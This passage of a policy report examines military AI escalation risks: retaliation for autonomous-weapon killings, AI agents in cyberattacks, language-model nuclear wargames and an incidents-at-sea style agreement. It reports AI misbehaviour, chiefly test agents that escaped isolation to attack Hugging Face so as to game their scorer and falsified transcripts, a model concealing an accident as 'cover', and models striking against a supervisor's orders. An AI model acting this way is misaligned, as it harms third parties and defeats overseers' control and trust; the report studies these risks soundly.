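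The USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people, is a partial precedent. The United States insisted that it was an accident, but according to The Forge, Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and Iranian leaders treated it as deliberate. They had little reason to care whether the crew or the ship's software had made the mistake. Yet Iran did not start a wider war, and it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq within weeks. A government may decide that it can't risk escalating even when it sees an accident as an attack.

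Retaliating for a real malfunction is also risky. The vessel's owner knows it ordered no attack, so it may see the retaliation as the first deliberate attack and feel obliged to respond.

### What studies of blame can tell us

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people want less retaliation when a foreign machine, rather than a foreign commander, chose to kill. The nearest research concerns blame. *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* (McManus, Mesick and Rutchick) compared reactions to identical harms by human and robot soldiers. Participants blamed a soldier who caused the harm directly more than one who had handed the task to a robot. The less involved the soldiers were in the harm, the more participants blamed others.

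That blame matters for retaliation mainly if it falls on the foreign government. Leys cites a study in which people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for bad outcomes, including lethal malfunctions, when the weapons were autonomous. If the same is true of foreign leaders, people might excuse the soldier but still blame the state. The comparison is loose, however, because assigning blame in a questionnaire is much easier than supporting an airstrike.

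Most research on public attitudes measures whether people approve of military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries and includes a measure of moral opposition to machines that make life-and-death decisions. The measure excludes objections based on consequences, such as escalation. *Algorithmic Aversion?* examines how concerns about accidents and responsibility affect attitudes to autonomous weapons, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* extends the study of support beyond the United States. Approval ratings don't show how people would react to an attack by such a weapon. Someone who finds these weapons abhorrent might want harsher revenge for a killing by one, or might be more willing to believe that it had malfunctioned.

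People care about intent when they judge the use of force. Inkstick reports six survey experiments by a researcher named Roblin in which support for using force fell as civilian deaths looked less accidental. The experiments measured support for military action, and people would probably be more suspicious if a foreign rival claimed an accident. A direct test would describe the same deaths to every participant and vary only whether a commander ordered the shot, the software chose it, or nobody could tell.

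### How AI agents strain restraint in cyberspace

Borghard and Lonergan (2019) explain restraint in cyberspace partly by the weakness of cyber weapons. A state that wants to retaliate may not have an operation ready, and if it does, the effects are uncertain and often limited. An article in War on the Rocks points out that an attack can also end a state's access to a network that was supplying valuable intelligence. Since cyberattacks usually do limited harm, their victims rarely have good reason to respond with bombs.

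An essay in Lawfare argues that attackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity of effects and control. Attackers need time to learn how a target works, so those in a hurry usually have to accept weaker effects or less control.

Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggled to predict results, had to work within complex classification rules and lacked enough experts for sophisticated attacks on a large scale. More capable agents could loosen several of these limits at once, but Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly by easing the shortage of experts. If agents can do the work of a large team, a state could prepare more operations, keep several in reserve and replace any access it loses.

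States and criminals are already using AI agents in cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, with AI doing roughly 80 to 90% of the work. Just Security describes a later month-long operation, also assisted by Claude, that stole data from several Mexican government agencies. In March 2026 the White House promised to adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. The Chinese and Mexican cases involved espionage and data theft, which governments have long tolerated. The two cases are good evidence that attackers need fewer experts, but not that cyberattacks have become as destructive as bombing.

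Faster preparation might sometimes prevent a wider war, because a government that could build a suitable cyber operation within days could answer a cyberattack without bombing. But its rival could respond just as quickly, and the exchange could grow before either government understood the damage. Automated defences may add to this risk. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) notes that they often have no real-time human override, because their value lies in acting at machine speed.

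Agents may also make attacks harder to trace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that confident attribution could become impossible. Hedgecock and Sukin's results suggest this uncertainty would reduce public support for retaliation, so governments might show more restraint at first. But it would also make attacks more tempting, and a government under repeated attack might eventually punish whichever rival it already suspected.

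### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents carried out a serious cyberattack that no government had ordered. The American company OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them communicated and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical.

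The attack bears on two of the conditions behind cyber restraint, slow preparation and human direction. The agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers about a day and a half after an agent first found working login details for the company. People had set the agents their original tasks, but the agents chose the target, divided up the work and recruited one another.

The investigation also shows how hard it would be to prove that nobody had ordered an attack. Wijk and colleagues had OpenAI's cooperation, more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and six days at the company, and they published their findings about six weeks after the period they studied. Agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsifications were small, and in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. But a government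 trying to prove its software had acted alone would have to rely on records like these, and its rival would want an answer within hours.

Hugging Face is a private company, so the incident did not test how states would respond. Suppose the agents had instead broken into a Chinese ministry during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials would have seen hundreds of capable attackers working together from an American company's computers, and American officials would have said that no one had sent them. If the damage had been slight, China might have tolerated the attack, as states usually tolerate hacking. If the agents had reached military networks, Chinese leaders would have had good reason to doubt the American explanation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments,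 so similar incidents may well happen again.

### Which lines could serve as firebreaks

No study has compared possible firebreaks for military AI, so the following assessment is this report's own analysis. The criteria, which build on Schelling's account of limits in war, are whether a rival could see each line, recognise its importance and gain from respecting it. By these criteria, AI makes the line between crewed and uncrewed targets more important but strains the older line between cyber and physical attack. A line between human-ordered and machine-chosen attacks looks too weak to rely on.

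| Possible line | Can a rival see it? | Would a rival recognise it? | Would a rival gain from respecting it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed or uncrewed target | Usually, at least afterwards | Probably, for cheap drones | Yes, while it can afford the losses |
| Human-ordered or machine-chosen attack | Rarely | Doubtful, without an agreed definition | Only if it believes the other side |
| Cyber or physical attack | Usually, once it finds the cause | Often, on past evidence | Yes, while the damage stays limited |

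Schelling thought a durable limit needed to rest on a difference of kind, and the presence of a crew is such a difference. Attacking uncrewed machines gives leaders a way to show anger without killing anyone, and MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's view that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". But the rules for attacks on uncrewed systems are unsettled. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and called it a hazard to navigation, while the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses this example to show how ambiguous the thresholds for uncrewed systems are. The distinction between crewed and uncrewed targets is also likely to weaken as armed forces come to depend on machines, because an army that has replaced most of its crews can no longer treat the destruction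 of its drones as a minor loss. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* raises the related question of how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be. A data centre may be one of a country's most important assets even if it has few people in it.

The distinction between human-ordered and machine-chosen attacks fails mainly because outsiders cannot tell which is which. Leys reports that experts disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that a system's degree of control over its actions may change during a mission. Even researchers working after the event have trouble. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* rates eleven cyber incidents for which governments or major companies have already named a culprit, but leaves three others unrated because the attacker's identity or the degree of autonomy is unresolved. Punishing governments less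 for killings that their machines chose would also give them a reason to leave more of those choices to machines. Two governments that already want to stop fighting can still use the distinction as an excuse, but it is unlikely to restrain a government that wants to retaliate.

The line between cyber and physical attack has the best record, having survived years of serious hacking. Kreps and Schneider's respondents were less willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack even when thousands had died. AI does not make cyberattacks harder to distinguish from physical ones, so the line should stay visible, but governments may benefit less from respecting it. A government can safely treat hacking as something less than war while intrusions are slow to prepare, limited in their effects and under someone's control. If agents could shut down hospitals and power stations in ten cities at once,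 and their owner could not reliably call them off, holding back would do the victim much more harm. The victim might then bomb the computers running the agents because it saw no other way to stop the attack.

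## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Firebreaks hold because leaders hesitate to cross them. In a crisis, some of the advice leaders receive may soon come from language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in writing. If a model lists a small nuclear strike as just another option, it could weaken a firebreak that leaders respect.

Hardly anyone proposes letting language models launch nuclear weapons, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of that decision. But a model can influence a decision without making it. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) imagine a staff officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. The commander might then choose from options the model drafted. Slovic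 and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had copies of a single model play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran the game with each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only model whose developers had not trained it on people's ratings of its answers, escalated most.

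The same year, Lamparth and colleagues ran a simulated US–China crisis with both language models and national security experts, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The game had no nuclear options, but the study is one of the few in this field that compare models with people.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, against each other. In each game, two players led nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Every model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

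On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The models picked from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. They saw a description of each option but no number or rank.

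Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

| Highest level reached, as a share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
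| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities, or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each percentage is out of 14, counting both sides of a model's game against itself. The top row may slightly overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because it includes threats to destroy cities, which don't require firing anything. Payne reports that models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

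GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without one. Its win rate against the other two models was also higher with a deadline, at 75% compared with zero. In one game, a mining concession would go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

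Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a strong preference for restraint, which the prospect of certain defeat could override. This is plausible but hard to confirm without access to OpenAI's training data. The effect of the deadline is also uncertain. A difference as large as that between one in six and eight in eight would rarely arise by chance, but the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was trying to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would run the same story with and without a deadline.

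### A firebreak higher up the ladder

In their written reasoning, all three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as different in kind from conventional fighting. Despite this firebreak, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games.

The models rarely escalated from limited nuclear strikes to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose full strategic war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of the scenario that warned of an imminent enemy attack. This pattern is some evidence against the Cold War argument that nuclear use has no natural stopping point, at least when the players are language models.

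But a firebreak that high leaves little room for error. GPT-5.2 reached full strategic war twice, both times because the accident rule made its chosen action more severe. In one game it had chosen a final warning, one step below the top. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident moved it up three steps to an attack on cities. The same three-step accident at the lowest nuclear level, where a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons, would only have led to a threat.

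The models also never made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of their 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the positions held before the crisis, which models chose 6.9% of the time. When one side took an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

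### Accidents that nobody explained

Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. Models that had an accident were prompted to consider telling their opponent, and they could have done so in the public statement they made each turn, but none ever did. In one game Claude wrote that its accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression. Payne compares this to the well-known human bias of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

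An opponent that assumed every surprise was deliberate would usually have been right. Accidents made up only about 7% of all actions, and models often broke their word on purpose. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its moves. Such an opponent would also have had little reason to believe a claim that a strike was an accident.

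The owner of the autonomous patrol vessel would have the same problem if it blamed a malfunction. A channel for explaining accidents helps only if the side that had the accident wants to use it and has not already ruined its credibility. Real governments have a stronger motive to explain themselves than Payne's players did, because they would suffer the effects of any war that followed.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

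Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A threat to destroy cities gained little until someone had used a nuclear weapon. Mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose full strategic war on the same turn, so a player could destroy its enemy's capital and win. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation, with statements that success required "decisive nuclear action" in one and that "all options must be considered" in another. Under these rules a concession mostly loses territory, so the lack of concessions is weak evidence about what a model would advise a real government to do.

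An informal experiment suggests that AI players' goals may strongly affect whether they escalate a crisis. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), who work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. In the first version, the AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the same side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

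League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one model, varying these two features separately. This would be inexpensive and would answer the most important question about these experiments.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer an explanation based on training data. The public literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would therefore have a distorted picture of how leaders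 think.

Payne's results show that the rules do not fully explain how far the games escalated, and that differences between the models must also play a part. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, under the same rules, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats to destroy cities and ended after 16 turns.

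*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining under severe damage, whereas every game in Payne's tournament had a winner.

These results are hard to compare with those from human players, because nobody has yet had people play Payne's game. In Schneider and colleagues' wargame, only 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the more severe scenario, but each team made a single move in it, while Payne's models had up to 40 turns in which they could use them. The crises and rules also differed. Panda and Reddie argue more broadly that games between models reveal only how models behave and are a poor guide to how people would act in a nuclear crisis. They are right, but this limitation matters less to anyone who wants to know what kind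 of advice a model would give.

Open-ended games, in which players write their own moves, need a referee to decide what each move achieves. If a language model referees as well as plays, its text determines both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists escalation through this kind of refereeing among five ways open-ended games can fail. It argues that militaries should use these games to look for faults in models, and should not base plans or policy on the results without a safety case that others can audit.

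### A test without a score

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark avoids some of these problems by asking models for advice on single decisions, with no territory to win. The AI company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built it. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) states that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark's 151 scenarios in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Of these, 76 are about escalation and the rest are about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

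In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

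These results resemble the human firebreak much more than Payne's do. Jensen and colleagues still worry about the threats, because software that readily suggests them could make them seem more normal.

Models that were restrained about escalation were not always the most cooperative on other questions. GLM and Gemini declined to cooperate with arms control agreements in about 70% of their answers, and Claude declined more often than most. The fixed answer options may partly explain this. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. In the escalation scenarios, they chose it 19% of the time. Across all subjects, at least one of two expert reviewers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives the models proposed to the same model's usual earlier answer. The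 fixed options therefore distort the results somewhat, especially on arms control, but probably do not cause the main pattern.

### Different answers to the same question

All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The table shows the results for each model, with the most consistent first.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
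| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The models are less erratic than the 43% figure suggests. A model that chose the same option 85% of the time would give five matching answers only about 44% of the time (0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44). The right-hand column is more worrying because it shows that on 24% of prompts overall, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know that a second try might have produced different advice.

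Consistency is not the same as safety, though. Gemini was the steadiest model and also the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

### Country, framing and language

How often the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use depended heavily on the country they were advising. Averaged across the eight models, the share of answers that did so was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, while Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea.

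These differences could be prejudice absorbed from the training data, but they could also be reasonable. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and models advising China sometimes cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences bias, because they have no neutral standard to compare them with. A rival government might care more about the effect than the cause, since a model that American analysts used to predict North Korea's actions might lead them to expect nuclear threats too often.

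Adding pressure to the scenario had a smaller effect. One version added that the country's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. This increased nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and made no significant difference for the other five. A version that mentioned a tactical rather than a strategic strike affected only DeepSeek. Payne's deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more, but he also told the model that it would lose if it did nothing.

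The language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, ran crisis scenarios 30 times for each combination of model, scenario and language. In two of the three scenarios, three Claude models between them launched a strike in 52 of 180 runs in English but only 5 of 180 in Japanese. Most of the other models launched nearly every time, whatever the language.

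### One model, very different results

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so comparing its results shows how much depends on the test.

| Study | Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | Game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice question | Under 2% of answers |
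| Touchent | Crisis scenario, several languages | 93% to 100% of runs |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts games and another counts single answers, and a game with many turns gives a player many chances to use a nuclear weapon. But this explains only a little of the gap. Payne's deadline games lasted 11 turns on average, and a 2% chance of nuclear use each turn would lead to nuclear use in about 20% of 11-turn games, far below 100%. The rest must come from differences in the scenarios, the choices on offer and what counted as success.

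A headline figure such as "95% of games went nuclear" is therefore a poor guide to what a model would do as an adviser. Differences between models given identical prompts are more reliable, as are the changes that appear when researchers alter one thing at a time. A military that wants to use a model in that role would have to test it with the instructions, documents and software its officers would use.

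### Simple ways to reduce escalation

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, they should also be able to make it calmer. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rebuilding Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They chose it partly because they expected it to be hard to restrain, since its developers had done little to train it against harmful answers.

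The researchers tried lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, and adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt. An officer without technical training could make either kind of change. The researchers ran each version ten times and scored every action, from -2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
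|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation had a much smaller effect, lowering the score by 8%. No nuclear attacks occurred with the de-escalation prompt, but there had been only about six across all eight countries and ten runs of the unchanged game, so that result is less certain than the fall in the average score. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

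The study is a good reason not to treat a model's tendency to escalate as fixed, but it does not justify that much confidence, because it covers only one small model in one game that began without a crisis. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model more likely to give its most probable answer. That answer was milder in this case, but if it were a nuclear threat, a lower temperature would make the threat more likely.

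The game also gave no credit for achieving a country's aims, so a model that always backed down would have scored very well. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, which encouraged its opponents to press harder, and it lost. A commander needs advice that avoids needless escalation without inviting an attack, and no one has shown that adding a sentence to a prompt can produce such advice.

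Prompts can also fail to restrain models under pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders and stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. A frightened officer is also less likely to write a calm prompt.

### Newer models

Payne tested Claude Sonnet 4, and Jensen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5, but by November 2026 the current version was Sonnet 5.5. More capable models might understand the consequences of nuclear war better, or follow instructions to show restraint more reliably. They might also be better at recognising that a crisis is simulated, which would make their behaviour in it a worse guide to how they would act in a real one.

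Very few tests of these newer models seem to exist. One is *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test on a personal blog. Fitoussi told models that an enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 of their country's civilians, and that destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Most of the models usually chose to strike, whatever the nationality of the victims. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese or Iranian, 21 when they came from an invented country, and none when they were American.

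Fitoussi then had Claude play both sides of a confrontation, changing only the names. As the United States, it struck China in 10 of 12 runs, and as China, it never struck the United States. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance, but they come from one short scenario. The pattern was also weaker in Haiku 5.5 and absent in Opus 5.5, two other models from the same company.

If the pattern held in real use, two governments that consulted the same model could get opposite advice about the same exchange of fire. League and Dawson point out that a state could gain an advantage by learning which models its adversary uses and how they tend to behave. A government that expected its rival's model to recommend restraint might take risks it would otherwise avoid, even though the rival's leaders could ignore the recommendation.

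## Rules for encounters between autonomous military systems

Rival governments can agree on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, though each has little influence over the advice a language model gives the other's leaders. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for crewed forces in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Horowitz and Scharre have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

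### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, Soviet and American forces regularly harassed each other at sea. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes aircraft flying low over ships, ships deliberately bumping each other, and mock attacks. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea as it came round again, killing everyone aboard. The naval historian David Winkler, cited in a 2018 U.S. Naval Institute article, attributes the incidents to the growth of the Soviet fleet after the Cuban missile crisis.

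Even small collisions could cause political trouble. In 1967 Soviet and American warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, thinks the collisions were probably accidental, and they did little more than dent the ships. But Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, said that future orders to American captains should include the possible use of weapons. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, commander of the Soviet Navy, replied that it was easy to imagine the result if warships opened fire whenever they collided. According to McKinney's (2019) review of Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, Soviet officials also seem to have feared that one of their own inexperienced officers would start a confrontation between the superpowers.

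The United States proposed talks in the spring of 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, and the two navies signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It applies outside territorial waters. The Federation of American Scientists and Pedrozo summarise its rules, under which each side's ships and aircraft must:

- stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, even when one is spying on the other;
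- keep out of the way of the other side's formations, and of ships that are launching or recovering aircraft;
- not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns or torpedo tubes;
- not light up the bridge of the other side's ships, drop dangerous objects near them or perform aerobatics over them;
- announce dangerous activities, usually three to five days ahead.

A 1973 protocol added a ban on simulated attacks against non-military ships. In 1974 the two navies adopted a code of signals that captains can send by flag, flashing light or radio to tell each other what they are about to do.

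The agreement has no inspectors or court, so the two navies handle suspected violations themselves. The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008), an instruction to American commanders, describes the procedure. A captain who suspects a violation reports it promptly, and the U.S. Navy can raise it with the Russian naval attaché in Washington without this counting as a diplomatic protest. A detailed written report follows within 15 working days, and the two navies discuss the reports at an annual meeting. The instruction calls video "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". To prove that a ship aimed its guns, a crew needs footage or a series of photographs that shows the weapons moving.

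The navies kept these discussions private. In a 2023 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler recalls that the US Navy had a stamp reading "for US-USSR eyes only" for papers it planned to discuss at the meetings. An American diplomat who attended two of the meetings in the 1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that a pilot had broken the rules and say that the pilot would be punished.

### Whether the agreement reduced incidents

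Within two years of the agreement, incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. In the autumn of 1973, nearly 150 Soviet and American warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and no serious incident occurred between them. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

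These figures do not prove that the agreement caused the improvement. Relations were improving in 1972, and both governments might have restrained their captains anyway. The early 1980s are a better test because relations were poor. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting. A legal adviser argued that the meeting was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow as planned. In 1983 Lehman said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those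 practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

The meetings could also help with incidents that the agreement did not cover. In 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. At that summer's meeting a Soviet admiral called such operations needlessly provocative. According to McKinney, the admiral's American counterpart agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The next year the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to assert that right so provocatively.

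Almost all of this evidence comes from Americans. McKinney criticises Winkler's history for using virtually no Russian sources, so it is unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault. Horowitz, more cautious than many admirers of the agreement, writes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". The record is stronger on how the navies handled incidents than on how many they prevented, since the cases from 1980 and 1988 show in detail how a complaint led to a discussion and sometimes to a change in behaviour.

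The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union. American and Russian delegations were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). Winkler wrote in 2023 that the agreement remained in place despite the war in Ukraine.

### A similar agreement for autonomous systems

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would apply mainly in the air and at sea. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another state's forces. States would share information about plans to deploy such systems in disputed areas. Their militaries would consult each other to settle questions, and might set up a hotline for use during an incident. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

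An older precedent is prize law, which began in the 12th century and was developed by European states between the 15th and 19th centuries. It regulated which ships a warship or privateer (a private ship licensed to attack enemy trade) could attack in wartime, how ships identified themselves, when they could use force and seize cargo, and how they had to treat captured crews. States needed these rules because captains at sea were out of contact with their governments. An autonomous vessel that has lost its radio link is in a similar position.

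In the case of the patrol vessel that killed two coastguard crew members, such an agreement would include advance notice, a minimum distance and a channel for asking questions afterwards. It could not by itself remove doubt about whether someone had ordered the shot.

Copying the 1972 text would leave gaps, however. The patrol vessel was in waters that both states claimed, and the 1972 agreement does not apply in territorial waters. Many of its rules also rely on a captain's judgement. Ships must "remain well clear" of each other, but the agreement sets no distance, and the US Navy orders its crews to respect the spirit of the rules as well as the letter. Simple software would need a specific distance, while a system based on a language model could interpret a looser rule, but the other side would find its behaviour harder to predict. An autonomous vessel would also have to understand signals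 from human crews, who may use flags or speak accented English over a poor radio link.

New rules would be easier to apply to autonomous vessels than to crewed ones. When the navies agreed to end a dangerous practice in the 1980s, they had to rely on hundreds of officers to follow new instructions. A navy could correct every autonomous vessel of one type with a software update, but a fault in the update could also spread to the whole fleet before anyone noticed it.

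### Checking behaviour instead of code

Arms control agreements for autonomous weapons are hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is. A state could let inspectors read its software, but that might reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and the state could install a different version after they left.

Rules of conduct avoid much of this difficulty because they concern what a vessel does. A coastguard crew can film a patrol vessel coming too close or aiming its gun, and can record its position with radar, without knowing whether a program or a distant operator was steering. The rule still has to concern something visible. A ban on coming within 500 metres of another ship is easy to check, but a ban on approaching "with hostile intent" would bring back the original problem because the crew cannot observe intent.

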